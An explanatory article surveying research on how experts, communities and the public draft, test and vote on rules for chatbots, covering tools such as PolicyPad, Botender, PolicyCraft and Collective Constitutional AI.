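In a simulated online shop, a model that trained only on real successes rose from 13 to 62 points out of 100 within a week and stayed there. Models that judged their own work reached about 55 in a week, then fell to 27 by the end of the second week. In another version, a separate model used the shoppers' reactions to decide which attempts had succeeded. Three of five runs collapsed after the first night because this model had classified polite thanks as approval when the shoppers were giving up.

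With a stricter reader, which first checked whether the shopper had given a clear verdict, four of five runs stayed at 53 to 60 points for two weeks. By day 60 those four had fallen to between 9 and 22, even though few of their lessons were failures. Kongsilp doesn't know why they fell. The skill was also very basic, since the models were mostly learning to complete a purchase instead of browsing until they ran out of steps.

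In a second test, where the model handled customer service, reading reactions correctly wasn't enough. The simulated customers couldn't see whether the model had really changed their booking or order, and they often thanked it sincerely when it hadn't. About 80% of the conversations chosen for training were failures, and the larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4% in a month. The rate also fell, to 13%, when the model was trained only on real successes, so training on failures explains only part of the decline.

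People often praise a chatbot's reply before they can know whether its advice works. Someone who clicks kudos on a VacationBot itinerary hasn't taken the trip yet and can't tell from the reply whether the train connections work. If the praise becomes a written principle, a person can at least read it and delete it after missing a train, which they can't do if a model has been trained on the itinerary itself.

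## How groups of experts draft rules from cases

People who ask a chatbot for legal or psychological advice often can't tell whether the answer is sound, so their reactions are a poor basis for rules. Professionals can judge better, and since 2023 several research teams have had small groups of them discuss or write chatbot rules together. The groups usually start from cases, which are example questions or conversations, and discuss what the chatbot should say in each.

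### The 2024 workshops with OpenAI

From January to April 2024, OpenAI and a few outside researchers held 19 online workshops with nine mental health experts to design rules for how a model should answer people who ask about their mental health. Eight of the experts had doctorates in clinical psychology. Over 15 weeks, the experts sorted example questions into categories, drafted rules in a shared spreadsheet and voted on them.

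Two papers describe what a team from the University of Washington observed there. *Policy Prototyping for LLMs* (Feng, Cheong and colleagues, 2024) does not name the company or the field. A later paper by Feng and colleagues, on PolicyPad, the tool that grew out of the workshops, names both. Both quote the same nine experts, so they are evidence from one study.

The experts' biggest problem was that they couldn't see how their rules affected the model's behavior. One of them said that playing down a client's feelings can be useful in therapy but that a model would struggle to judge when, so the group wrote a rule against it. They had no model that followed their rules, so they couldn't check whether the rule worked. Another expert worried that a sensible rule might have "an unanticipated consequence you don't realize". The experts could have tried their rules in a public chatbot, but the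 researchers saw nobody do so, perhaps because the experts were busy with the workshop or didn't know how to set a system prompt.

The mental health experts also spent a lot of time on wording, which several of them regretted. The researchers suggest leaving most of the wording to a language model once the experts have supplied the substance. Someone still has to check the result, since a model can change a rule while tidying it, as EvalLM's reviewer did with one participant's criterion.

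The experts had richer discussions once they had cases to look at. When a user had mentioned dark thoughts, one expert wanted the model to ask how severe they were and how long they had lasted. Another proposed asking the user to rate how safe they felt from 0 to 10, and a third suggested asking what the user could afford, so that the model could refer them to a suitable service. By reading many cases, the experts also learned which faults recurred and therefore deserved a rule.

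The experts valued talking to each other live. One said colleagues had raised points that "just never occurred to me". The group also quickly settled some disagreements that might have dragged on in written comments.

Based on these observations, Feng and colleagues proposed policy prototyping, in which a small group drafts rules for a model and immediately tests them on example conversations. They contrast it with Collective Constitutional AI, an earlier project in which members of the US public wrote and voted on principles. Developers then trained a model on those principles without first letting participants test and revise them.

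### How a group works in PolicyPad

The experts helped design PolicyPad during the last three workshops. The first version was a shared document with a chatbot beside it and the cases in a separate file. The experts kept going back to the cases while they wrote, so the researchers moved the cases into a side panel and later into the document.

A session in the finished tool involves these activities, which the group can repeat in any order:

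1. The facilitator loads some cases and a few heuristics, which are quality guidelines for the policy. In the study, there were three. Statements should be clear and precise, they should say when they apply only in some situations, and the policy should draw on real professional practice.
2. The group writes the policy together in the shared document. Anyone can insert a link to a case, and if someone flags a bad reply, the link glows orange for the others.
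3. Each person tests the policy in a private sidebar. They can have the model answer the last message of a case again, or continue the conversation as the user.
4. The group can put tentative rules in a drafting block, which everyone can read but the model ignores.
5. When someone saves a snapshot of the policy, the tool generates a new reply to every case and keeps the old ones for comparison. A model also checks the policy against the heuristics, and the group can overrule it.
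6. The group can open a case in the document and edit the reply together. The tool then suggests a rule based on their edits.

The snapshots address the main complaint from the workshops, because a rule written for one case may spoil the reply to another. Unlike Lee and Kahng's tool, PolicyPad has no model judge to mark the new replies, so people have to read them all. This is manageable with the five cases each group had per task but wouldn't be with 200. Each snapshot also produces only one new reply per case, so some of the changes will be due to chance.

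The experts' policy goes into the system prompt of Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta. Feng and colleagues chose this model because its training included no detailed policy beyond basic safeguards, which makes the effect of the experts' rules easier to see. But a company would want to use the rules with a model already trained to handle crisis hotlines and legal disclaimers in certain ways, and the rules might work differently in that model.

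### What the experts wrote

Feng and colleagues tested PolicyPad with 22 experts, 10 in mental health and 12 in law, in eight groups of two to four. Each group spent 25 minutes drafting with PolicyPad and 25 minutes with a simpler editor, which had the same shared document and model but no heuristics, built-in cases or suggested rules. One task was to write rules about conversational tone, and the other was to write guardrails, or firm limits on what the model may do. The researchers varied the order and the pairing of tasks with editors.

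Five of the mental health experts had taken part in the 2024 workshops, so they were testing a tool they had helped design. Nine of the legal experts were still studying for a degree, although all 12 had at least two years' experience with clients.

The researchers then checked whether each statement added anything to three existing sets of rules: OpenAI's Model Spec (its published guidelines for model behaviour), Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude, and principles from earlier workshops with lawyers. They used GPT-4.1 to screen every statement three times, with different definitions of novelty, and kept only those it classified as novel every time. Two of the researchers made the final decision. At first they agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.41). They settled most of their differences by discussion and counted the two statements they couldn't agree on as not novel.

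| | PolicyPad | Simpler editor |
|---|---|---|
| Novel statements | 40 | 10 |
| Share of all statements that were novel | 51.9% | 18.2% |
| Typical rating for covering important considerations (out of 5) | 4 | 4 |
| Typical rating for agreement with the policy (out of 5) | 4 | 4 |

These percentages imply that the groups wrote about 77 statements with PolicyPad and 55 with the simpler editor. Experts in the same field rated another group's policy, and their ratings didn't differ significantly between the tools.

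Many of the novel statements were about when the model should hand over to a person. One mental health group allowed the model to offer empathy and reassurance but wanted a therapist to take over when the user needed a specific treatment, such as exposure and response prevention for obsessive-compulsive disorder. A legal group wrote that the model should answer "what can I do" questions and leave "what should I do" questions to a lawyer. This rule is much easier to apply than "don't give legal advice", although many users will phrase a "should" question as a "can" question.

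Others described procedures. Two groups told the model to use motivational interviewing, a technique in which a therapist helps clients find their own reasons to change, unless someone is at high risk. Another group wanted the model to give details of crisis services with very little other text. Several groups wanted the model to say early on that the conversation isn't confidential, or that confidentiality has limits.

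The experts also wanted the model to ask for key facts first. For legal questions these included the user's jurisdiction and, in criminal cases, the date of the offence. One mental health group listed how long the problem had lasted, how distressing it was and what the user had already tried.

### Novelty, acceptance and agreement

Novel rules aren't necessarily good. One legal group's policy required the user to state their jurisdiction before the model gave a full response. This makes sense for a dispute with a landlord, but it would annoy someone who only wants to know what a legal term means. The people Sharma and colleagues interviewed had little patience with chatbots, and some would probably have left the chat rather than answer.

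The comparison also made novelty fairly easy to achieve, because the Model Spec and Claude's constitution cover every subject a user might raise, so a rule about a particular therapy is almost certain to be new. The researchers may have largely measured how specific the rules were. Specific rules are often useful, as the vague principles in the ConstitutionMaker study showed, but a developer could also get them by asking for more detail. Anthropic replaced its list in January 2026, so some of the statements may no longer be novel.

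The heuristics may explain part of PolicyPad's advantage. One was to draw on real professional practice, which led three mental health groups to start discussing motivational interviewing. The simpler editor lacked this reminder. Adding that one sentence might have narrowed the gap, so the study doesn't show how much the more elaborate features contributed.

The equal ratings are also inconclusive. Experts rated both sets of policies highly, so any difference would have been hard to detect, and they were rating the rules rather than the chatbot's behaviour. A better test would have experts compare replies to new cases without knowing which policy produced them. Louie and colleagues did something close to this with the AI patients in Roleplay-doh.

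The groups accepted every suggested rule, but this is also weak evidence of quality, since they could treat a suggestion as a first draft. Feng and colleagues don't say how many suggestions there were. People may also find it harder to reject a suggestion in front of colleagues, after working on the reply together, than when they see it alone. Still, the suggestions helped one slow group get started.

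Participants rarely challenged each other openly. Feng and colleagues think participants may have wanted to seem diplomatic, especially with people they had just met, although half the groups included people who already knew each other. Similar professional training could also have led participants to genuinely agree.

But the groups' policies differed. Mental health experts disagreed about whether a model should ever act like a therapist, which some thought could help people on long waiting lists. On tone, some wanted generic replies until the model had assessed the user, while others wanted its empathy to match the user's distress. Some legal experts thought it irresponsible for a model to suggest legal action, but others didn't mind because a model isn't bound by lawyers' rules. Agreement within one group is therefore weak evidence of what the profession thinks, and a company that consulted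 only that group would get a policy that looked uncontroversial.

The legal experts also questioned the heuristic about professional practice. One suggested removing it because lawyers' rules of professional responsibility don't apply to non-lawyers. Another pointed out that if those rules did apply, the model couldn't suggest answers at all. The mental health groups were more willing to carry over their own routines. One wanted the model to explain when it would break confidentiality, as a therapist does with a new client, and to say that the setting isn't confidential. Without that second statement, users could wrongly assume that the rest of the conversation is private, as it would be with a therapist.

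### Recording individual judgements first

Having people decide on their answers before a discussion can keep polite agreement from hiding disagreement. *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But…* (Cheong, Xia and colleagues, 2024) describes seven workshops that did this with 20 legal experts in August 2023. The researchers had collected 33 cases, mostly about everyday matters such as housing, employment and family law, from an online legal advice forum and from legal practice. Each expert chose two to four cases and spent 10 to 15 minutes alone deciding how a chatbot should respond. They could pick from seven strategies, ranging from a content warning to recommending what the user should do, or write their own. They then explained their choices to the group.

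The experts produced 25 factors that should affect a reply, including the user's location and legal knowledge, what is at stake and who else might get hurt. Some would be hard for a layperson to think of. For example, what someone tells a lawyer is usually privileged, but if they tell a chatbot, an opponent in court may be able to obtain it.

The experts agreed much less about what the chatbot should do. Most preferred replies that gave legal information without applying it to the user's situation. Nobody chose the content warning, and few wanted the chatbot to recommend actions. Experts who used AI more often were more open to tailored replies, so the policy would depend partly on who came to the workshop.

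Even information and opinion were hard to tell apart. According to the experts, a chatbot may say that drunk driving is illegal in Washington State, but it would be giving an opinion if it said that a person who fell asleep in the driver's seat of a parked car after drinking could be guilty of it. Many experts wanted the chatbot to ask follow-up questions to find out which facts matter, but one objected that this already requires legal judgement, saying, "You're starting to make the AI become your lawyer."

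The PolicyPad paper says these experts all agreed that a chatbot shouldn't recommend actions. But Cheong and colleagues themselves report a few votes for recommending them and only limited consensus about responses. The later legal groups, who disagreed on this point, therefore differed less from the earlier experts than the PolicyPad paper suggests.

Cheong and colleagues recommend discussing cases because it brings out considerations that surveys and abstract principles miss. Their workshops make this plausible but had no comparison group that discussed principles without cases. They also acknowledge that they can't say how each of the 25 factors should change a reply. For example, a developer who reads that the user's location matters still has to decide whether the chatbot should ask for it, guess it or refuse to answer without it.

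### Turning a few cases into many

The same legal workshops were the start of a larger plan. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, proposed building a collection of cases together with judgements about which replies are appropriate, so that a model could consult them when it meets a new question. (They count six workshops rather than seven, but the 20 experts are the same.)

In one of their cases, the owner of a popular mobile game company asks what the company's legal strategy should be. The games are free, and the company earns money from small purchases, advertisements and selling user data. The experts said a good reply would depend on where the company operates, what kind of data it collects, what its terms of service say, whether any players are children, and whether the advertisers collect data too.

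GPT-4 then wrote new versions of the case that varied one of these factors. It wrote three for the advertisers, in which they collect no data, collect data but keep it to themselves, or collect data and share it with the company. In the last step, members of the public would rate how appropriate and how harmful five kinds of reply to each version are, from a refusal to a specific answer with facts. They could also correct cases that made no sense.

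Changing one factor at a time is a good way to find where a rule stops applying. If people approve of the same reply to all three versions, the advertisers' behaviour probably doesn't matter. If they don't, the rule needs a condition. ConstitutionMaker's budget rule went wrong because it wasn't based on this sort of comparison.

However, the number of judgements grows quickly. If each of the 33 original cases had five factors with three versions each, there would be 495 new cases. Rating five replies to each on the team's three questions would take 7,425 answers, even with one rater per case. These cases would still miss combinations of factors, such as a game that is popular with children and also shares their data. Covering every combination would take 3<sup>5</sup> = 243 versions of each original case.

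Feng and colleagues presented the repository as a proposal with examples and didn't test whether it improves a model's replies. They expected it to work with different models because it is separate from any of them, but they didn't test that either.

### If-then rules over groups of cases

*Policy Maps* (Lam, Hohman and colleagues, 2024) describes Policy Projector, a tool developed at Apple that adds a layer of "concepts" between specific cases and more general principles. A concept is a named and defined group of cases, such as "medical advice", and a model decides which cases belong to it. Policies are if-then rules about concepts. For example, if a text contains both medical advice and an endorsement, the chatbot should remove the endorsement and add a source.

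Principles are often vague because their terms can be read in more than one way. For example, a principle might tell a chatbot to recommend a doctor whenever someone asks a medical question. Its writer may have meant only requests for medical advice, while the model includes any question about medicine. Policy Projector shows the writer which cases the model has counted as medical and lets them change the definition. It also puts all the cases on a map, with similar ones close together, so that people can look for areas that no policy covers.

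Twelve people who worked on AI safety at Apple tried it for about an hour each. They said they normally stored their policies in shared documents and slide decks, and found it hard to keep the policies consistent or connect them to real examples. Their task was to write safety rules for an imaginary feature that summarises emails and text messages, using 400 messages that testers had written to cause trouble.

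They wrote 24 policies and defined 31 concepts of their own, 28 of them distinct. Ten policies blocked the summary, ten added a warning, and four removed something from it. Nobody used the option to add content. All 12 found it easier than usual to spot gaps, and 11 found the tool helpful for writing policies.

One policy shows both the value of the approach and a weakness of the version they used. A participant noticed that blocking violent messages could hide a threat from the person it was aimed at, and wrote a rule to show the summary with a warning instead. But the tool could only join concepts with "and", so the rule applied only to messages that contained violent content, graphic violence, violence between people and a threat all at once. Read literally, it didn't cover someone who calmly threatened to come round that evening. The participant had wanted "or", which Lam and colleagues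 added afterwards.

Applying a clear rule also depends on a model recognising its concepts. Lam and colleagues tested ten of the participants' concepts and found that GPT-4o mini classified 85.8% of sampled messages correctly. Precision was 67.2%, so about a third of the messages it assigned to a concept didn't belong there. This is acceptable when a person reviews the matches, as the researchers intended, but not when the rule blocks messages automatically. Recall was 99.2%, but this is probably an overestimate because the sample included most of the messages that the model had matched and fewer than one in 20 of the others, where any misses would be.

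The tool could also change the summaries themselves by training a small Llama model on a few corrected examples. Training on five examples took about 24 seconds and reduced the share of summaries containing an unwanted concept, such as name-calling or graphic violence, from 72% to 31%.

As with PolicyPad, we don't know whether the policies were better than what participants would have written without the tool. Lam and colleagues say they can't tell from their study, because it had no controlled comparison and participants may just have been pleased to get any tool.

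### Keeping cases as well as rules

In PolicyPad, people use cases mainly to think of rules and test them. In a case repository, cases also serve as precedents that a model can compare with a new question. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, a legal essay written mostly in 2024, Caputo (2026) argues that a model needs both principles and cases, much as a judge relies on statutes and past decisions.

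One argument for drafting rules from cases starts from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who held that general rules have a core of clear meaning and a vague edge. Nobody can foresee every situation at the edge, so courts settle them one by one, and each decision makes the rule a little clearer. A model given only the word "fair" has to rely on whatever it learned about fairness in training. If it is also given decisions that people considered fair, it can look for what they have in common, and its designers can better predict what it will do next.

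Cases can also help people who disagree about principles. Caputo draws on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argues that people can often agree on the outcome of a case without agreeing on the reason. The mental health experts who couldn't agree on whether a model should act like a therapist might still approve the same reply to someone who has panic attacks and a three-month wait for treatment. In the PolicyPad paper, Feng and colleagues similarly suggest holding further sessions with cases chosen to probe a disagreement, which might show that it is narrower than it looked.

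But precedents have problems too, because any two cases are alike in countless ways and a model has to work out which similarities matter. Hart's example is a father who takes off his hat in church to show his son how to behave. The boy can't tell from this alone whether it matters which hand his father used or where he put the hat. Principles inferred from a single chat have the same weakness, and adding cases helps only if they differ in the right respects.

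In a case repository, experts choose which factors matter, and Caputo objects that this leaves out everyone else's view. He would let the public choose principles, have a model generate borderline examples of each, and ask people whether the principle covers them. This would be more democratic, but in law it could miss problems that only lawyers know about, such as the lack of attorney-client privilege. It seems better to have experts suggest the factors and let the public add to them.

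Caputo also thinks it impractical to collect enough cases to cover nearly every situation, and the arithmetic for the mobile game supports this. Old cases also need upkeep, because a judgement about privacy may be wrong after the law changes, and people's standards shift as they see more outputs. Courts can overrule a precedent and legislatures can pass a new law, and a repository would similarly need someone with the authority to retire a case. Otherwise, the model could find two contradictory precedents, which is no better than two contradictory rules.

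When Caputo wrote the essay in spring 2024, nobody had used the case-repository approach to train a language model. He has since begun working with the University of Washington team that proposed it.

### Putting experts' rules into use

Feng and colleagues don't report whether OpenAI adopted any of the rules from the 2024 workshops. They recommend policy prototyping for a model that has already had basic safety training, before the developer spends heavily on training it to follow a detailed policy. The wording is still easy to change at that stage. The resulting policy would be a rough draft, and the developer would still have to refine the wording and get legal approval.

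Feng and colleagues paid the 22 experts in the PolicyPad study $150 each for one 90-minute session per group, a modest direct cost of $3,300. But keeping a policy up to date would require repeated sessions. All but two of the experts were based in the US, so a chatbot with users worldwide would also need many more groups. Feng and colleagues suggest that professional bodies such as the American Psychological Association could run sessions at their conferences.

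Experts may also have reason to hesitate, because a therapist who teaches a chatbot to respond well could be helping to build a cheaper substitute. Feng and colleagues reply that taking part gives professionals some say in what the chatbot does, and several groups used that influence to write rules that steer the model away from imitating them. These rules may protect users from a poor imitation of a therapist, but they also protect therapists from competition, and a developer reading the policy would struggle to tell which motive was behind a given rule.

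## How communities write and revise rules for shared chatbots

A chatbot's users may want different rules from the professionals who advise on it, and may disagree with each other. Someone who dislikes their own travel bot's answers can add a rule without asking anyone, but a bot in a group chat answers everybody. The group first has to decide whose reactions count, how a proposal becomes a rule, and how members can change the rule later.

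### Proposing a rule for a Discord bot

Discord is a chat platform divided into communities called servers. Many servers use bots to welcome newcomers, answer questions or warn people who break the rules, but their developers are often outsiders who know little about the community. *Botender* (Kuo, Seering and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that lets members design a bot together without writing code.

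A Botender bot has a list of tasks. Each task has a trigger, which describes when the bot should respond, and an action, which describes what it should do, so a task works like a conditional principle. One group in the study wanted a bot that calmed people down. The trigger was "Detect angry or aggressive language", and the action was to talk like an old cowboy soothing his horse.

When someone posts a message, one model compares it with every task's trigger and picks the most relevant task, or none. A second model then writes the reply using only that task's action. Because the bot never follows two actions at once, it avoids many of the conflicts that arise in one long list of principles. But if two triggers fit the same message, the bot runs only one of the tasks, which may not be the one members expected.

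A change to the bot goes through these steps:

1. A member writes a proposal, usually with a first draft of the trigger and action. The system announces it on Discord and opens a discussion thread.
2. The proposal page shows how the bot would reply to several invented messages. Members can give each reply a thumbs up or down, which saves it as a test case.
3. Other members can edit the draft. Before saving an edit, they have to rerun the bot on the saved cases, see some new ones, and vote on at least one reply.
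4. Members vote on whether to deploy the change. It needs three upvotes by default, and each voter must have judged at least one saved case.
5. Once the proposal has enough upvotes, a member can deploy it to the live bot.

A thumbs down shows other members what someone disliked but, unlike a critique in ConstitutionMaker, doesn't change the rule. A person then has to reword the trigger or action without help from a model. One participant had expected the bot to learn from the votes, and another wanted to explain to it why a reply was bad. Kuo and colleagues suggest that a later version could turn such explanations into proposed edits. They wouldn't let the bot rewrite its own rules without members seeing the changes, because communities often want to keep control of the systems they rely on.

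### How Botender generates cases

The invented messages are meant to make members reconsider a rule or discover that they disagree about it. GPT-4.1 looks for three kinds of problem in the draft:

- The wording may be ambiguous. Members could all approve a rule against "inappropriate language" and mean different things by it.
- The wording may be too narrow. A list of banned words can miss related words, and it also catches harmless uses of the listed ones.
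- The rule may harm the community even if it works as written, for example by correcting newcomers so strictly that they stop posting.

ConstitutionMaker's users also wrote rules that were too vague or too narrow. A problem specific to shared bots is that a rule can satisfy its author but still drive other people away.

For each kind of problem, a detector picks out a suspect phrase, such as "aggressive language" in the cowboy task. A generator then writes a message that tests one reading of the phrase, perhaps from a player swearing at a game they keep losing. The system sends this message to the bot, and an evaluator checks whether the bot's reply reveals the problem. The evaluator rejects cases that show only the obvious reading, or a difference too slight for most people to notice. Finally, a selector picks five of the cases that passed all three searches.

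Testing the real reply is sensible because a message that looks tricky may cause no problems. When checking for narrow wording, the detector also infers the rule's broader goal and describes situations that the goal should cover but the wording leaves out. By contrast, the similar inputs in Lee and Kahng's tool all stayed within the original trigger.

Kuo and colleagues tested Botender's cases on 90 people with experience of online communities. Each person read one of nine bot instructions and compared five of Botender's cases with five ordinary test cases, without knowing which were which. Most thought Botender's set revealed more ways to improve the instruction. Ratings of individual cases differed less. Botender's cases averaged 4.1 for revealing improvements and 3.9 for being likely to divide opinion, while the ordinary cases averaged 3.5 and 3.2.

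The researchers chose the nine instructions for their common faults, which probably helped a method designed to find them. Participants only guessed whether other people would disagree, and nobody had to rewrite an instruction, so the test doesn't show that the cases lead to better rules.

### Five days on six servers

The researchers then paid 31 people $100 each to use Botender on their own servers for five days. Every participant had to create or edit at least one proposal a day, and each group had to deploy at least three tasks.

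| Server | Participants / all members | Proposals | Tasks deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close friends | 5 / 5 | 32 | 18 |
| Fans of an indie band | 3 / 17 | 3 | 4 |
| Research lab | 6 / 27 | 23 | 10 |
| Gaming community | 6 / 50 | 37 | 17 |
| Friends and their friends | 5 / 66 | 28 | 16 |
| Student hackathon club | 6 / 429 | 14 | 4 |

The generator produced 95% of the 800 test cases that the groups saved. Participants said 59% of their edits responded to specific cases and 37% to general issues. On a 7-point scale, they rated the cases 6.31 on average for revealing ways to improve the bot and 5.45 for revealing possible disagreements. They also felt the bot reflected their community's needs and culture (6.10), and 30 of the 31 participants wanted to keep using Botender.

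Seeing a bot's replies changed some groups' decisions. One group hesitated over a "gaslighting" bot after finding that its replies dismissed people's feelings. Another was nervous about a task that mentioned religion, but approved it after seeing the bot handle the subject appropriately in test cases. Both groups would have had trouble predicting the replies from the wording alone.

The study had no comparison group, so we don't know how the same people would have done with a shared document and a test bot. The share of generated cases was also high partly because the design showed new ones to everyone who edited a draft and required a vote before saving.

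Participants wanted warnings about tasks with overlapping triggers, but the generator doesn't check for conflicts between tasks. They also mentioned that the bot can't block messages, and that it reads one message at a time, so it can't follow a conversation or remember a birthday. The three people from the band's server found little to disagree about, which may mean that they agreed or that the cases didn't reveal their differences. The only person who didn't want to continue was an administrator who thought they should be able to remove a task without collecting votes.

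The default of three upvotes is also a much larger share of a small group than of a large one. It required everyone taking part in the band's group to agree, but only half of each six-person group. On a server of 429 people, the same default would let fewer than 1% of members change the bot for everyone. Communities can raise the threshold, and Kuo and colleagues accept that larger ones would need a different way of deciding.

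### Separating bad wording from real disagreement

People who argue about a rule may want different outcomes, or they may want the same outcome but read the wording differently. *PolicyCraft* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an earlier system from some of the same researchers, is meant to distinguish these two kinds of disagreement. In the study, students wrote rules for their own use of AI in class, but the method would also suit rules for a chatbot.

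In PolicyCraft, a member attaches a case to a policy and says whether the current policy would allow it and whether it should be allowed. Other members vote only on whether it should be allowed, and they can't see the votes until they have cast their own. If the policy allows something that most people would forbid, or the reverse, a yellow alert suggests editing the policy. If most people are unsure, no alert appears, because the group needs to discuss the case before anyone can word a rule about it.

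In one example, a policy let students use AI to brainstorm as long as the ideas ultimately came from the students. Someone added a case they thought the policy wrongly ruled out, others agreed, and the alert appeared. A student then revised the policy, which eventually won majority support.

The study ran for three days in two university classes, with 68 students. The researchers randomly assigned students in each class to either the full system or a version that had policies and discussion threads but no features for cases. Students then voted on which policies to adopt.

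| | Class 1: plain | Class 1: PolicyCraft | Class 2: plain | Class 2: PolicyCraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 22 | 20 | 14 | 12 |
| Policies written | 31 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Policies with majority support | 7 (23%) | 14 (74%) | 7 (37%) | 8 (73%) |
| Average entropy of the votes | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.27 |

To count as having majority support, a policy's upvotes had to exceed its downvotes by more than half the number of students in the group. Entropy measures how evenly the votes split. If p<sub>u</sub> and p<sub>d</sub> are the shares of upvotes and downvotes, it is

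−(p<sub>u</sub> log<sub>2</sub> p<sub>u</sub> + p<sub>d</sub> log<sub>2</sub> p<sub>d</sub>)

The entropy of a vote is 1 for an even split and 0 for a unanimous result. A policy that passed by 18 votes to 1 scores about 0.30, while a proposal to make students submit their chat logs, which lost by 13 to 4, scores about 0.79. Entropy doesn't distinguish approval from rejection, so a policy that everyone votes against also counts as perfect consensus. The share of policies with majority support is therefore more useful than entropy.

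In the second class, students using PolicyCraft wrote only one more well-supported policy than students using the plain version. The main benefit was that fewer of their policies failed. They also found it easier to understand why people agreed or disagreed, and 32% of their edits responded to a case someone else had shared, compared with 19% in the plain version. The built-in AI assistants probably contributed little, because the 32 students who had them used them only 26 times in total.

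These results come from only four groups, and students in a group influence each other, so one persuasive person could have shifted a whole column of the table. Two of the researchers also taught the classes. Students from outside the classes rated the quality of the policies, and their ratings showed no significant difference. Some liked PolicyCraft's more specific rules, while others thought there was too much to keep track of. The teachers merged and tidied the policies themselves before adopting them.

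Kuo and colleagues reply that a community's rules don't have to seem better to everyone if the people who must follow the rules support them. They also note that people tend to like rules they helped write, but this can't explain the difference between the two groups, since both wrote their own.

### Four communities discuss chatbot answers

All the students in a class can help write a chatbot's rules, but a public chatbot has too many users for that, and those it treats worst may have little say. *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study, consulted people from four historically marginalised groups in the United States: women, Latina/o/x people, African Americans and Southeast Asians. Between December 2022 and March 2023, 44 people took part in eight 90-minute online sessions.

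The researchers first asked experts on hateful speech for themes relevant to each group. A language model then wrote sample conversations on these themes, playing both a hostile user and a chatbot. For each session, the researchers chose six to ten samples, looking for answers that were neither harmless nor blatantly offensive. In one, a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia asks about a scholarship, and the chatbot says the engineer is "no longer considered underprivileged" because of five years in the industry. A participant thought the chatbot should have admitted that it couldn't tell and suggested where the engineer could find out.

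Participants rated the answers alone, discussed them with a moderator, and rated them again. Each community had two sessions with different people. The researchers asked the first group which themes were missing and used its suggestions when preparing samples for the second.

Two researchers turned the comments into rules. If someone objected that an answer sounded judgemental and mean, the provisional rule was that the chatbot should not be rude or judgemental towards the user. The researchers merged similar rules from different sessions, and four outside experts checked the wording against what participants had said. This produced 38 rules.

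Bergman and colleagues then compared these with the published rules for Anthropic's Claude, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. They sorted every rule into one or more of ten categories, seven of which appear here.

| Share of category labels | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 | STELA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 30.5% | 37.5% | 73.3% | 10.6% |
| Honest | 15.9% | 20.8% | 0% | 10.6% |
| Respects human rights | 11.0% | 0% | 13.3% | 0% |
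| Impartial | 0% | 4.2% | 0% | 21.3% |
| Helpful | 4.9% | 16.7% | 6.7% | 19.1% |
| Humble | 4.9% | 4.2% | 0% | 12.8% |
| Factual | 2.4% | 8.3% | 6.7% | 10.6% |

The communities put much more weight on fair, well-sourced answers that admit uncertainty than on preventing harm, even though the researchers had built the samples around offensive speech. All four communities wanted reliable sources and no stereotypes. Other rules, such as the Latina/o/x participants' rule against calling undocumented immigrants "illegal aliens", came from only one community.

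Nobody produced a rule about existential risk, which Claude's list covered, but this absence is harder to interpret because people discussing a scholarship have little reason to bring it up. The study also had no group from the general population, so it can't show that marginalisation explains the differences. A later survey of the US public also produced rules that stressed impartiality more than Claude's did, so some of the differences may be between developers and everyone else.

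The researchers didn't train or prompt a model with the 38 rules, and they acknowledge that nobody knows yet whether such rules reduce harm more than developers' own rules do. Claude's rules have also changed since the comparison.

### Voting on principles without seeing answers

That survey was part of *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a project by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project. It reached far more people than the focus groups by asking them to vote on short statements, such as that the AI should be respectful. The 1,002 US adults who took part, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region, cast 38,252 votes and wrote 1,127 statements of their own. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant suggestions, which left 275 statements.

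Simply taking the most popular statements could let a large group outvote a small one every time. The researchers instead used software to divide participants into opinion groups according to how they voted, which produced two groups. They then scored each statement s by its "group-aware consensus":

GAC(s) = P(agree with s | group A) × P(agree with s | group B)

If 95% of group A and 60% of group B agree with a statement, its score is 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57, below the 0.723 that was required for inclusion. If group A were twice as large as group B, the statement would still fail, even though about 83% of all participants would support it.

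The researchers merged similar statements and reworded each as an instruction for choosing between two answers, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". They then trained one model on this public constitution and another on Anthropic's standard one, keeping everything else the same. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The public one put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid.

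The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, and did equally well at maths and general knowledge. Human raters found the two about equally helpful. The harmlessness result is less clear. The public model scored 0 and the standard one 22, a difference that Huang and colleagues call barely significant. But they label the scores "harmfulness" in one place and conclude elsewhere that the models are equivalent. A 22-point gap on this scale means that raters would prefer the better model, whichever that is, about 53% of the time.

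Of these community projects, only this one trained a model on the resulting rules, but it didn't measure directly whether the model followed them. Participants never saw how a principle would change an answer, and they couldn't discuss the principles with each other. Two people can both vote for "unbiased" answers and then disagree about whether a particular answer is biased. PolicyCraft's cases are designed to reveal such disagreements. Huang and colleagues suggest adding examples of model behaviour and some deliberation.

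The consensus score also removes the statements that divide people most. This protects minorities from rules they strongly oppose, but the constitution then contains few rules on the questions where a community needs a decision. When two accepted principles conflict, the model has to resolve the conflict itself.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Community Models* describes a prototype that lets any group use its own constitution to shape an open model, so the approach doesn't depend on a company's own model.

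### Public goals and expert rules

People with a good goal can still vote for a rule that won't achieve it. *Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who wants a chatbot to help people in a health crisis survive. She has no medical training, so she may prefer an answer that makes survival less likely. Two people who share her goal may also disagree about a rule only because they expect it to have different effects.

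The researchers propose asking the public for goals and having experts write the rules. They tried this on three kinds of mental health questions, from general information to emergencies. About 300 people representative of the US public discussed what they wanted, and GPT-4 drafted goals from the statements with the widest agreement. Seven mental health experts refined these goals, and about 300 other members of the public voted on them. A goal needed more than 75% support overall and more than 66% in every group the researchers examined, including groups by age, religion and political party.

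Between 96% and 98% of people supported the final sets of goals. An earlier project that asked the public about a mental health policy, rather than its goals, reached 76% support. Konya and colleagues think people agree on goals more easily because they don't have to agree about what will work. That seems right, but it also makes the high support less impressive, since few people would vote against keeping someone in a crisis safe.

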